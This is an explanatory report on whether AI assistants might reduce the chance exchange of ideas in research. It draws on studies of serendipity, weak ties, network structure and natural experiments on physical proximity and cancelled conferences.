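# Will AI assistants reduce the chance exchange of ideas that research depends on?

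## What is the chance exchange of ideas, and how could AI assistants reduce it?

The chance exchange of ideas is the unplanned part of communication between researchers, such as a remark over lunch that turns into a project, or an article that happens to sit next to the one a reader came for. Scholars of science usually discuss it as serendipity. It depends on people coming across each other and each other's writing. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have also been able to take their questions to large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text that reply in ordinary prose. These models will explain a method or summarise a literature at any hour, so researchers don't have to go to a colleague. People disagree about whether this convenience reduces the chance exchange of ideas.

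A chance conversation led to a study of how AI assistants affect research teams, *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026). In the acknowledgements, Bianchini and Coroama thank a colleague, Henry Sauermann, for suggesting "over coffee" that they use contribution statements as a data source, and they say the research grew from that idea. These statements are standard notes in a paper that record who designed the study, who wrote the software and so on. Using the statements from about 120,000 articles in the journal PLOS ONE, Bianchini and Coroama found that since ChatGPT's release, fewer members of a team take part in each research task than earlier trends would suggest.

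Sauermann was a useful person to talk to because he had already published on how scientific teams divide their labour. An AI assistant might well have named the same data if either author had asked it the right question, but people talking over coffee don't need to have that question ready.

It is hard to say how much research starts this way, because most informal help is poorly recorded. Paul-Hus, Mongeon and colleagues (2016), in *The sum of it all*, counted the people thanked in about a million papers from 2015. In the social sciences, the average paper had 2.7 authors and thanked 2.8 people. Only some of those people had supplied an idea, while others had lent data or tidied a manuscript. The count also misses the many helpers who are never thanked. Paul-Hus and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Laudel, who interviewed researchers, analysed 133 publications and concluded that about half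 of all contributions received no public recognition.

### Luck and the skill of noticing

The English writer Horace Walpole coined "serendipity" in a letter of January 28, 1754. According to a 2004 review in American Scientist of Robert Merton and Elinor Barber's history of the word, Walpole took it from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who kept making discoveries "by accidents and sagacity". One prince worked out that a mule blind in the right eye had passed along the road, because something had eaten the grass only on the left side, where it was worse. He came across the grass by accident, but needed sagacity to draw the conclusion. Later users of the word have tended to drop one of these two elements, with some scientists using it to mean a lucky situation and others a personal gift. The ambiguity mattered because, if discovery were mostly luck,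 it was not obvious what made scientists experts. The standard reply was Louis Pasteur's remark that chance favours the prepared mind.

An episode from the history of lighting separates the two halves neatly. In 1912 the chemist William Ramsay passed an electric charge through newly discovered gases in front of an audience of about 500, to show off their colours. Everybody in the room had the same luck. Only the engineer Georges Claude saw a commercial lamp in it, and so came the neon light. The story appears in the collection that Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, assembled largely from Merton's private archive, with a warning that many such anecdotes are embellished or apocryphal. (Yaqub's acknowledgements, fittingly, credit a colleague with the suggestion to mine the archive.)

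Yaqub sorted more than a hundred discoveries into four types, based on whether the researcher had a particular problem in mind and what the discovery turned out to solve. Yaqub named the types after Walpole, Merton, the science administrator Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

| Type | What the researcher was after | What the discovery solved | Example from Yaqub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | A particular problem | A different problem | Investigators looking into a 1943 explosion found that mustard gas lowers white blood cell counts, which pointed towards chemotherapy |
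| Mertonian | A particular problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Goodyear, after a decade of trying to make rubber withstand heat, let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Bushian | Nothing in particular | A problem that already existed | Roentgen, tinkering with another physicist's experiment, noticed a strange glow and found X-rays |
| Stephanian | Nothing in particular | A problem that came up later | Benedictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, and later learned of injuries from flying glass in car accidents |

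Serendipity is finding something valuable that one was not looking for, and recognising its value. This definition covers every case in the table. In Goodyear's case, nobody was looking for the route he found. The coffee with Sauermann may belong in the same row as Goodyear, if Bianchini and Coroama already had their question and lacked only the data.

The chance exchange of ideas is the part of serendipity that depends on other people. Chatbots can't affect the physical accidents, such as those with hot stoves and cracked flasks, that lead to other discoveries. Yaqub lists the role of other people as one of four mechanisms of serendipity, along with theory, the individual observer and error, and argues that each is necessary to some degree. Peter Agre, for example, was trying to isolate a blood group antigen when a second protein kept turning up in the tests and looked like contamination.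 Agre then visited a former haematology professor, who suggested that the protein might be a channel through the cell membrane, and Agre went on to prove it.

Sometimes people pass on an idea without setting out to give advice. Copeland (2019), in *On serendipity in science*, retells the isolation of vitamin C. Joseph Svirbely had worked on scurvy in Charles King's laboratory, then happened to end up in Albert Szent-Györgyi's laboratory in Hungary, which had an unidentified chemical called hexuronic acid. Svirbely's arrival led to the test that identified it as vitamin C, and Szent-Györgyi received a Nobel Prize for the work. Svirbely had a tie to each laboratory, meaning a relationship through which information can pass between two people. His arrival was also a cross-cutting encounter, which is contact with a person or text from outside one's own group or speciality. Sociologists have a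 theory of why acquaintances supply more of these encounters than close friends do. More contact is not always better, since a tight and uniform network can become an echo chamber, and Yaqub suspects that such networks produce less serendipity.

### What researchers now ask a machine

In this report, an AI assistant is a system based on a large language model that researchers ask for answers, literature, ideas or work, in place of or alongside people and search tools. The term includes chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and run an analysis themselves. It excludes programs built for a single scientific job, such as predicting the shape of a protein, because no researcher would have asked a colleague in the corridor to do that job.

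Researchers already use AI widely. The publisher Springer Nature surveyed 10,480 researchers in March 2026. Its summary of the results, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), reports that nearly half often use AI to gather information and to edit. The share was around 48 percent among researchers with under three years' experience and 34 percent among those with twenty years or more. This gap is relevant because newcomers have yet to build ties with other researchers.

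Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists about their use of AI tools for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). About 81 percent had used generative AI in their research, and 20 percent used coding agents more than once a week. The respondents had signed up for a study that offered them access to Claude, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. The most common use was writing code, followed by editing prose, then getting advice on methods and background on earlier research. The last two uses are the most relevant here, and Sauermann's help to Bianchini and Coroama was an example of advice on methods.

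### Tao's version of the worry

In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published in March 2026 as *Terence Tao*, the mathematician Terence Tao described the chance discoveries that research might lose. As a graduate student, he would go to the library for one article, have to take out the whole journal, and sometimes find the next article interesting too. Now people type the title into "a search engine or an AI" and get only what they wanted. Tao said that chance conversations were lost in a similar way when universities moved their meetings online during the pandemic. Academics met nearly as many people as before, but they had to schedule every meeting, so they no longer knocked on a colleague's door or chatted with whoever was getting coffee. Tao finds that even the events he attends out of obligation tend to pay off, because they make him talk to people he otherwise wouldn't.

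Both main examples are really about other technologies. Search engines ended most journal browsing years before ChatGPT, and video calls did away with chance meetings in corridors. Tao acknowledges this when he speaks of a danger "not just with AI" in societies that have become very good at optimising everything. The effect of AI assistants should therefore be measured against how researchers worked in 2022, when they already had search engines and full calendars. A comparison with the days when students browsed library shelves would make the loss look much larger than anything AI could have caused.

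Still, AI assistants may reduce chance discovery more than search engines did. *Cultivating Serendipity and Protecting Night Science* (Wink, 2026) argues this from a librarian's point of view. A search engine often fails on the first attempt, so users reword the query, learn what their question really was, and come across half-related sources along the way. A chatbot's reply is complete and fits the query, so users have less reason to keep looking. One reader who had moved almost all of their searching to language models commented under the post that they had felt some loss of serendipity but found it acceptable for most things. Another commenter, from the publishing technology company Atypon, expected AI to increase serendipity because it can connect literatures that no single reader would combine, given how little one person can browse.

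Tao told Patel that AI will speed up science in many ways, but said it is also possible that "by destroying serendipity we actually inhibit certain types of progress".

### The argument in three steps

To get from Tao's possibility to a prediction, one has to accept three separate claims:

1. Researchers who have an AI assistant ask other people less.
2. The exchanges that disappear used to carry ideas from outside the researcher's own group.
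3. Nothing else brings those ideas in.

The first claim is about displacement, where an exchange between people fails to happen because someone asked an AI assistant instead. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) provides some direct support. In its experiment, 248 knowledge workers judged short descriptions of AI-assisted work and reported weaker intentions to ask colleagues for help. People don't always act on their intentions, however, and the claim could be true even if the displacement is harmless. Science loses very little when someone no longer asks the person at the next desk why a script won't run.

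That is why the argument depends so heavily on the second claim. An exchange matters for serendipity because the person answering may add something they weren't asked about. For example, a researcher asks a colleague about a statistical test, and the colleague answers, then mentions that a group in another building has the same problem with bird migration data. How often this happens surely depends on the colleague.

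The third claim fails if there is substitution, meaning that an AI assistant supplies the unexpected idea that a person would have supplied. *Serendipity with Generative AI* (2026) argues that AI systems can show a researcher far more pieces of existing knowledge than anyone could find alone, which should make chance discoveries more frequent. The third claim also fails if AI assistants lead people to new human contacts. Tao gives an example, though he doesn't connect it to serendipity. AI tools and proof-checking software now allow a high-school student to join a mathematics project and make a real contribution, which previously required years of training.

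### The same argument as a sum

The three claims fit into one line of arithmetic:

*change in outside ideas = ideas supplied by the AI assistant + ideas from new contacts it makes possible − (encounters lost × chance that each carried a useful idea)*

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher starts using an AI assistant and, over a year, has 100 fewer exchanges with colleagues. The researcher also gains three useful outside ideas that they would not otherwise have had, two from the assistant and one from new contacts. Suppose also that a talk with a close teammate has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the researcher a useful outside idea, and a talk with someone from another field has a 1 in 10 chance.

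If all 100 lost exchanges were with teammates, the loss is 100 × 0.01, or one idea, and the researcher comes out two ideas ahead. If 40 of the 100 were instead with people from other fields, the loss is 60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.1, or 4.6 ideas, and the researcher ends up 1.6 ideas behind. With these numbers, the researcher has a net loss when more than 22 of the 100 lost exchanges are with people from other fields. A survey that only counted conversations would show the same drop in both cases.

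The size of the gain also matters. If the assistant supplied five ideas instead of two, the researcher in the bad case would finish 1.4 ahead. But the same technology can produce a net gain or a net loss depending on which conversations it displaces, and there are decent arguments both ways about which those would be. Questions with a definite answer are the easiest to hand to a machine, and people mostly put those questions to whoever sits nearest, which suggests the loss would be small. On the other hand, a stranger in another department is more trouble to ask than a teammate, so an AI assistant saves the most effort when it replaces the stranger. Tao learns new areas of mathematics by making friends with people who work in them and having them teach him the basic tricks, which AI assistants also explain well.

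The sum is crude because it covers only the person who asks, although the person who answers also learns what someone elsewhere is working on. It also treats all ideas as equal, and Yaqub points out that a few serendipitous discoveries may matter more than many small ones. A researcher who gained three modest ideas and lost one like Svirbely's could be worse off, even though the sum would show a gain.

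The last term, how often a conversation leads to something useful, is the hardest to estimate. Copeland argues that people can recognise serendipity only in hindsight, once something valuable has come of it, and notes that missed discoveries are rarely written up. We know the vitamin C story because Svirbely did go to Hungary. Had he gone somewhere else, nobody would have known that a useful meeting had been missed. Famous accidents are therefore little help in working out how often an ordinary conversation is useful. That requires cases in which something other than the researchers' own choice determined who met whom, and a record of what they did afterwards.

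## Why do acquaintances bring new ideas, and can a community be too connected?

News from outside a person's circle tends to arrive through acquaintances. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), starting from the observation that a person's close friends usually know each other.

Granovetter defined the strength of a tie as a combination of time spent together, emotional intensity, confiding and the exchange of favours. A weak tie, such as one with an acquaintance, has little of any of these. Suppose Ana has strong ties to both Ben and Chloe. If she spends 60 percent of her time with Ben and, independently, 40 percent with Chloe, all three will be together 24 percent of the time, so Ben and Chloe will meet. They will probably get on, because people resemble their close friends and both are close to Ana. If they don't, Ana's friendships come under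 strain. One person should therefore rarely have strong ties to two people who have no tie to each other. Granovetter cited an analysis of 651 maps of who chose whom as a friend. In 90 percent of them, this pattern was less common than it would be by chance.

Granovetter defines a bridge as the only path between two people, which makes it the only route for news between one person's contacts and the other's. Ana's strong tie to Ben can't be a bridge, because Chloe also knows Ben and could pass a message between them. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has any other strong ties, which is unusual. Bridges are therefore nearly always weak ties, though most weak ties are not bridges, since plenty of acquaintances know all the same people. The slightly looser term "bridging tie" covers any tie between two groups that have few or no other connections to each other.

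If this is right, a rumour should travel further through acquaintances than through friends. In a Michigan junior high school, two researchers asked 851 pupils to rank their eight best friends, then traced how many pupils they could reach by following only certain choices from one pupil to the next. They reached the fewest through first and second choices, because close friends kept naming each other, and the most through seventh and eighth choices.

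### From job leads to ideas

Granovetter's own evidence came from people in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who had found the job through a contact, only 9 were seeing that contact at least twice a week at the time, while 30 did so less often but more than once a year, and 15 once a year or less. Some had half forgotten that the contact existed.

Granovetter reports an obvious objection to this in a footnote. Most people have far more acquaintances than friends, so most job leads would come from acquaintances even if every tie were equally useful. He replies that close friends try harder to help, which ought to make up for their small numbers, but concedes that settling the question would require knowing how many acquaintances people have.

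Between 2015 and 2019, the professional networking site LinkedIn ran experiments that randomly varied the "People You May Know" recommendations shown to more than 20 million members, which led some to add more weak ties and others more strong ones. The analysts counted a tie as having led to a job when one person joined a company where the other had worked at least a year earlier, provided that the two had already been connected for a year. In a simple correlation, strong ties looked more useful, but the experiments reversed this result. Moderately weak ties, in which a new contact shared about ten mutual contacts with the member, were the most likely to lead to a job, and ties with fewer or more mutual contacts were less likely to do so. When tie strength was measured by how often the two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties did best.

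These experiments are the strongest causal evidence for Granovetter's theory, but they measured job moves, not the spread of ideas. A job opening is among the simplest kinds of news to pass on, because one sentence is enough and the recipient immediately knows how to use it.

The best-known evidence on ideas comes from the sociologist Ronald Burt's *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004). A structural hole is a gap between two groups that have few or no ties to each other. Burt argued that people within a group come to think alike, so someone with contacts in both groups sees options that neither group sees. In his account, such a person can at least tell each group what the other is struggling with. With more effort, they can bring a practice that works in one group to the other, notice that a problem in one group resembles a problem in the other, or combine both groups' ways of working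 into something new.

Burt tested the idea on 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company in 2001. The company's network had many holes, with only 15 of the 514 connections among its 89 most senior supply-chain people directly linking managers in different business units. Burt asked every manager for the one thing they would change about the supply chain and received 455 ideas. Two senior executives rated the ideas on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. They could also dismiss an idea without rating it, which one of them did for anything too local, vague or "too whiny".

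Burt measured how much each manager's contacts talked to one another. Among the third of managers whose contacts were least connected to each other, ideas scored 2.4 on average, and both judges dismissed 14 percent of them. Among the third whose contacts were most connected, the average was 1.5 and the judges dismissed 43 percent. The relationship held after Burt allowed for rank, age and education.

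This association doesn't show that the managers' networks gave them good ideas, because nobody assigned the managers to their networks. Burt warns that the association itself can't be causal because "networks do not act". People with good ideas may attract contacts from other departments. The judges also ran large business units, and might have especially favored ideas that helped units work together. Burt doubted this, but said that ruling it out would take an experiment.

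People with bridging ties seem to benefit from the skills they develop through exposure to different ways of thinking, according to Chicago Booth's *Neighbor Networks*, an account of Burt's later work. The newer results called into question the usual assumption that the benefit is information. If that assumption is right, someone with a well-connected colleague should do almost as well as the colleague, who can pass the information on. An AI assistant can provide information from another field, but its user may miss the practice of dealing with people who find the user's assumptions strange.

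### What close colleagues do better

Weak ties bring unfamiliar news, but not much of it. *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off* (Aral and Van Alstyne, 2011) analysed ten months of e-mail, including the content of the messages, at an executive recruiting firm with 14 offices. When a recruiter's network became more varied by one standard deviation (a standard measure of spread), the recruiter exchanged about 21 percent less with each contact. An increase of one standard deviation in communication per contact was associated with 0.35 standard deviations more new information in total, compared with only 0.07 for the same increase in network variety. Variety had a larger, though still modest, effect on the range of topics in the messages.

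Close contacts bring more new information than distant ones when what they know changes quickly or covers many topics. Distant contacts bring more when knowledge changes slowly and each group knows different things. By this reasoning, someone in a field where results appear weekly could learn more new things from the person at the next desk than from a friend in another department whom they see twice a year.

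The same point holds with the invented odds from the earlier sum (1 in 100 for a teammate, 1 in 10 for someone from another field). Two hundred working days of talking to the teammate would yield two ideas, ten times the 0.2 from two lunches a year with the outsider. But each lunch is ten times as likely to yield an idea as a chat with the teammate. When an AI assistant displaces a conversation, the loss depends on the value of that conversation.

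Weak ties also work less well when the knowledge is complex. Morten Hansen (1999), in *The Search-Transfer Problem*, studied 120 product-development projects in 41 divisions of a large electronics company. Weak ties to other divisions helped a team find useful knowledge but made it harder to transfer complex knowledge, which usually takes a close working relationship and a lot of patient explaining. As a result, weak ties sped up projects that needed simple knowledge and slowed down those that needed complex knowledge.

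An AI assistant might make a weak tie more valuable. An acquaintance needs only a minute to mention that ecologists have a method for some problem, and the assistant can then explain the method at length. This works best for methods that somebody has written up properly, and worst for know-how that people pick up by working alongside each other.

### Two groups of ten

A small example shows how much can depend on one tie. Suppose two research groups have ten people each, and everyone knows everyone else in their own group, which makes 45 ties per group. If one person in the first group also knows one person in the second, there are 91 ties in total, and only one of them connects the groups.

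There are 100 ways to pick one person from each group, and news can pass between all 100 pairs, though slowly. For 81 of them, it has to be passed on by both people at the ends of the bridge. Removing a tie between two members of the same group cuts nobody off, since the two still have eight colleagues in common. As many as 72 of the 91 ties could be removed without cutting anyone off, provided they were the right 72. But removing the bridge alone would end contact between all 100 pairs.

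| Change | Ties left between people | Cross-group pairs that news can pass between |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 100 |
| Remove one tie within a group | 90 | 100 |
| Remove 72 ties within the groups, leaving each group in one piece | 19 | 100 |
| Remove the bridge | 90 | 0 |
| Remove the bridge and give everyone an AI assistant | 90 | 0, unless the assistant passes news on |

The loss would be hard to detect in a survey. Suppose each pair within a group talks once every working day and the two people at the bridge talk once a month. In a month of 20 working days, there would be 1,800 conversations within the groups and one between them. Losing the bridge would reduce the total by less than 0.1 percent.

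The last row of the table covers the case where all 20 people consult the same AI assistant. Someone drawing the network could add the assistant as a twenty-first member with a tie to everyone. On paper, the two groups would then be better connected than before, because every cross-group pair would be two steps apart, which is closer than most of them were.

But a path in a network is useful only if the points along it pass information on. Suppose someone in the first group has noticed that older people misread one question in a popular questionnaire, but hasn't written this up. Someone in the second group is about to use that questionnaire. The old bridge could have carried the warning. The assistant can discuss the questionnaire with the second researcher, but the warning isn't in its training data or in anything it can look up. Even if the first researcher complained about the question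 to the same assistant last week, the complaint normally stays in that conversation. And the second researcher has no particular reason to ask about that question.

The assistant would restore the bridge if it carried messages between the two groups. This could happen if the first group posted its observation somewhere the assistant can search, or if both groups used an assistant with a shared memory. Either way, somebody has to record the observation where the other group's assistant can find it. With a shared memory, the assistant must also recognise who would want to know and be free to tell them, things a colleague does over lunch without much thought.

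So the assistant in the example works more like a very good library than like a twenty-first colleague. It may well bring both groups ideas from fields that neither has heard of without connecting the groups to each other. Granovetter considered a similar case, a town completely divided into cliques. Leaflets and radio announcements could tell everybody about a new organisation, but studies of mass communication had found that people rarely act on such information unless somebody they know also passes it on. A chatbot that answers follow-up questions is more persuasive than a leaflet, so people may act on what it tells them without also hearing it from somebody they know.

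### When less communication helps

So far, losing contact has looked harmless at best. A separate line of research suggests that it can do some good.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), imagines four medical researchers deciding whether a new treatment is better than the old one. It is, but they don't know that. Their estimates of the probability that it is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think best, so only the last two test the new one. Both happen to get a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40 percent chance of appearing if the new treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse.

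If all four share their results, the probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below one half, so everyone goes back to the old treatment. Testing the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, so the group never discovers its mistake. The chance of two such results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other's result, they would still have put the probability at about 0.56 and run another test, which could have revealed the mistake.

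Zollman then ran computer simulations of larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In one version, the simulated researchers sat in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. In another, everyone saw all the results. The ring settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six researchers and again found that sparser networks were generally slower but more reliable.

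One of Zollman's networks resembles a community with a shared AI assistant. It is a ring in which everybody also sees the results of one researcher in the middle. Bala and Goyal called such figures a "royal family". Unlucky results from the middle researcher mislead the whole ring, and this network was less reliable than the plain ring. It was still more reliable than the network in which everybody saw everybody's results. The trouble therefore comes from people reacting to the same evidence at the same time, which can happen even without a central figure.

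Other models have produced similar results for problems with many possible solutions. David Lazer and Allan Friedman, in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), simulated people who copy a neighbour's solution if it beats their own and otherwise try a small change. On complex problems, well-connected groups did better at first because good solutions spread quickly, but they stopped improving once everyone had the same one. Poorly connected groups kept different solutions for longer and ended up with better answers.

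Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found the same thing with real people in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). Their participants worked on a computer task in which the best results came from combining discoveries from different lines of exploration. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was doing best and so abandoned the other lines. Groups of the same size with only partial contact kept more variety and reached complex solutions that the fully connected groups never found.

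In each case, people stop looking for a better answer once they can see a good one, so a delay in the news keeps some of them looking. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many things can help groups by keeping solutions varied for a while before the group agrees, including sparse networks, garbled messages and reluctance to change one's mind. A community can therefore maintain variety without cutting anybody off, if it tolerates some stubborn members.

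The benefit is also fragile. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the settings of models like Zollman's and found that less communication helped under only some of them. In the example of the four medical researchers, the benefit would disappear if each experiment were large enough to mislead only 10 percent of the time. One bad result would then lower even the most optimistic researcher's confidence from 0.66 to about 0.18, and that researcher would give up without hearing from anyone else. The group would abandon the treatment in the 1 percent of cases where both tests went wrong, whether or not its members talked. Silence would therefore offer no protection, and it would keep the two sceptics from learning of the good results in the 81 percent of cases where both tests came out right.

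Isolation does not work best in these models either. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks in Zollman's search had so few ties that removing any one would have split the group, but none was split. Tom Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which members of some groups saw each other's solutions all the time, some never, and some every third round. The groups with occasional contact did best because their members explored alone for a while and then copied whatever had worked.

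For the two groups of ten, these results suggest that most of the 90 ties inside the groups are dispensable and some may do harm, but that the bridge is worth keeping. If AI assistants displaced only conversations between close teammates, they might leave researchers more time to develop separate ideas, provided the researchers get different answers while they are apart. Zollman's optimist kept trying the new treatment because a discouraging result had not reached them. If twenty researchers stop talking to each other and instead ask the same assistant whether an approach is worth trying, they may all get the same discouraging answer.

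## Does meeting in person lead to new research?

People who sit close together talk to each other more. Thomas Allen, a management scholar at MIT, asked staff in research laboratories whom they talked to about technical matters, and compared their answers with the distances between their desks. In *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977), Allen reported that the chance of two people talking at least once a week fell steeply over the first thirty metres or so. Beyond that, extra distance made little difference.

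Allen measured talk, which doesn't always lead to research. Seating is also rarely random. On the Jussieu science campus in Paris, labs in the same building used to be 2.75 times more likely to write papers together than other pairs of labs, but the university had already put related fields near each other. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from natural experiments, in which an outside event, such as a hurricane, a ban on alcohol or the removal of asbestos, changed conditions for some people and not for others.

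Working near other researchers can help in at least three ways. People find collaborators, hear remarks and results they didn't ask about, and can work closely on a project because meeting takes little effort. AI assistants probably threaten the unrequested remarks most, because these often come with answers that people can now get from an assistant. Finding collaborators is less at risk, though some people do meet a future co-author by asking for help. Close work is at risk mainly if the assistant takes over a collaborator's share of it.

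### Finding a partner

The French government banned asbestos from public buildings after a 1996 report on its cancer risks. The Jussieu campus was full of asbestos, and removing it took 17 years and five waves of moves. Labs often had to move at short notice, with little say over where they went. In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, Catalini (2018) used 39,527 papers from these labs to see what happened to 383 pairs of labs that ended up in the same building and 248 pairs that the moves separated.

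After becoming neighbours, labs were 3.5 times more likely to publish together, though the increase took at least two years to appear. It was about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is large only because so few pairs of labs work together (0.4 percent in a typical year). Most of the increase came from pairs that had previously used different keywords and cited different literature. Labs with more in common gained little, presumably because they already knew of each other from conferences and journals.

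Labs were not assigned to locations at random, so an influential lab might have lobbied for a spot beside a partner it had in mind. In that case, joint work should have started to rise before the move, but Catalini found no such rise. The small number of joint papers is a bigger worry. The result for dissimilar labs is significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong up to one time in ten.

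In 2012, Harvard Medical School required researchers who wanted a share of $800,000 for work on medical imaging to attend an evening event before applying. For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) spread the 402 participants over three nights and randomly assigned each person to one of four rooms, where they spent 90 minutes looking at each other's posters and talking. Two people in the same room had a 0.28 percent chance of later applying for a grant together, compared with 0.16 percent for two people in different rooms on the same night. That is a 75 percent increase, but it is based on only 19 same-room pairs who applied together, and about 11 would have done so anyway. The main estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level.

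After the event, everyone received a booklet with all 400 posters and contact details, and Harvard also had a searchable online database of its researchers. People in different rooms could therefore read about each other as easily as people in the same room, yet meeting still seems to have made a difference. An AI assistant that recommends collaborators based on their written work would improve on the booklet, because it could explain why a particular stranger is worth contacting. But the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a lack of written information is what keeps strangers from working together.

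Six years later the advantage had faded. Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed up 306 of the participants, who had worn electronic badges that recorded whom they faced and for how long. On average, sharing a room made no difference to how many papers two people wrote together. Among pairs whose clinical fields partly overlapped, talking seemed to add about 1.2 joint papers. But these pairs made up only 1.9 percent of the sample, and the margin of error ran from 0.2 fewer papers to 2.6 more.

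The largest of the three studies, *Lost in the Storm* by Campos, Leon and McQuillin, examines the effects of a cancelled conference. The American Political Science Association was due to meet in New Orleans on August 30, 2012, with about 4,200 people on the programme, but cancelled less than 48 hours before the start because of Hurricane Isaac. Campos, Leon and McQuillin counted how many of these people went on to write with someone else on the programme. They compared the change from earlier years with the change at a similar conference in the Midwest, which had gone ahead that April.

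Cancelling the conference reduced the share of people who teamed up by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16 percent. By a simpler calculation, it prevented 76 partnerships. The loss was clear only among people from different institutions. It was concentrated among those working on the same broad theme, whose chance of teaming up roughly doubles when a conference goes ahead. Oddly, people due to speak in the same session seem to have formed no fewer partnerships.

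Campos and colleagues found no detectable fall in the total number of papers political scientists published as a result, and some signs that people found co-authors elsewhere. Without the conference, though, people's new co-authors were more likely to know each other already, although this result is statistically clear only if one leaves out people who were on both conferences' programmes. Papers by pairs from the cancelled meeting also appeared in journals ranked about five places lower. The missing partnerships were therefore probably the kind that connects separate circles, which Granovetter and Burt would have worried about losing. The storm also cancelled the job interviews that the association runs at its meeting, which complicates these findings.

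The two one-off events had surprisingly similar effects, at roughly one partnership for every fifty people. Harvard got about eight extra pairs of applicants from 402 participants, and political science lost 76 pairs of co-authors from about 4,200. The Harvard participants spent about 600 hours in total in their rooms, or 75 hours for each extra pair. That is a lot of time, but a partnership is a much bigger result than a useful remark, and nobody counted how many useful remarks people exchanged.

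These studies disagree about who gains most from meeting. At Jussieu, labs with little in common gained most. At Harvard, the effect on grant applications was strongest for people in the same clinical area, and in political science, people with the same theme gained most. The length of contact may explain the difference. Two brain specialists can spot a joint project in ninety minutes, but a chemist and a physicist may need to share a building for a couple of years before either understands what the other could offer.

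### Hearing something nobody asked about

In 2013 the cell biologist William Earnshaw happened to attend a talk by Job Dekker and Leonid Mirny, who were modelling how chromosomes fold. Earnshaw realised that his lab had experimental methods that could improve their models, and he went up to them afterwards. Their three labs published the result in *Science* in 2018. Lane and colleagues tell this story as an example of a lucky encounter. Earnshaw found partners only because he had first heard about a problem he hadn't been looking for.

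The New Orleans cancellation offers a way to estimate how much such listening matters. Leite Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, tracked 29,142 conference papers. Presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. The programme of the cancelled meeting was already public, so anyone who wanted a paper on a given subject could have found its title and written to its author. Evidently, some people who cite a paper after a conference would not have looked for it otherwise.

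The Harvard badge study also measured what people picked up from each other. Librarians label medical papers with standard subject terms, so Lane and colleagues could count the terms that only one member of a pair had used before the event and that appeared in the other's papers afterwards. Among pairs with a moderate number of terms in common, talking raised the share of borrowed terms from about 4 percent to nearly 8 percent. That is about six new terms per scientist, roughly as many as a single paper has. Pairs with very few or very many terms in common showed no clear gain. This makes sense, since a remark has to be both new to the listener and meaningful to them.

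Researchers who work near each other for years take up more of each other's ideas. Five or more years after ending up in the same building, pairs of Jussieu labs were 20 percent more similar in the literature they cited, even after Catalini excluded the papers they had written together. The labs also began publishing in journals that only the other lab had used before. Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize in economics, described a similar experience. He had expected to make a career in statistics and probability models, but his office was close to Paul Samuelson's, and their regular conversations drew him towards mainstream economics.

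The evidence from outside universities is about inventors and their patents. In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) used smartphone location data from about 51,500 people who worked at patenting firms in Silicon Valley. They counted a meeting whenever workers from two firms were in the same place at the same time, then checked whether the firms cited each other's patents.

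People arrange to meet those they want to learn from, so firms whose workers meet might cite each other more even if the meetings had no effect. To test whether meetings between firms A and B lead to citations, Atkin and colleagues looked at meetings between A's neighbours and B's neighbours, choosing neighbours from industries that neither cite nor supply each other. If workers at those neighbouring firms often cross paths, the likely reason is that roads, housing and cafés bring people from the two locations together. Workers at A and B should then cross paths more often too, whether or not they have anything to discuss. The researchers also excluded meetings within five kilometres of either office, in case a firm had chosen its address so that its workers would run into particular people.

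By this method, removing a quarter of all meetings would reduce citations between firms by about 8 percent. Atkin and colleagues argue that chance meetings account for the effect, because the results were similar for meetings during working hours, when most planned meetings take place, and for meetings at other times. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The phone data also don't show whether two people spoke. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the places where paths crossed included doctors' waiting rooms, where most people avoid talking to others. And a patent citation shows that two inventions are related, but not that anyone passed on an idea.

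Andrews (2023), in *Bar Talk*, studied what happens when people lose a place to talk. When American states banned alcohol in the early twentieth century, patenting fell in counties that lost their saloons relative to counties that were already dry. An early version of the study put the drop at 15 percent, according to Neatorama's *How Prohibition Tossed a Wet Blanket on America's Inventors* (2019), a summary of an Atlas Obscura article with the same title. The decline was much smaller among women, whom saloons generally did not welcome. It was also smaller among serial inventors, who often worked for companies and could talk to colleagues there.

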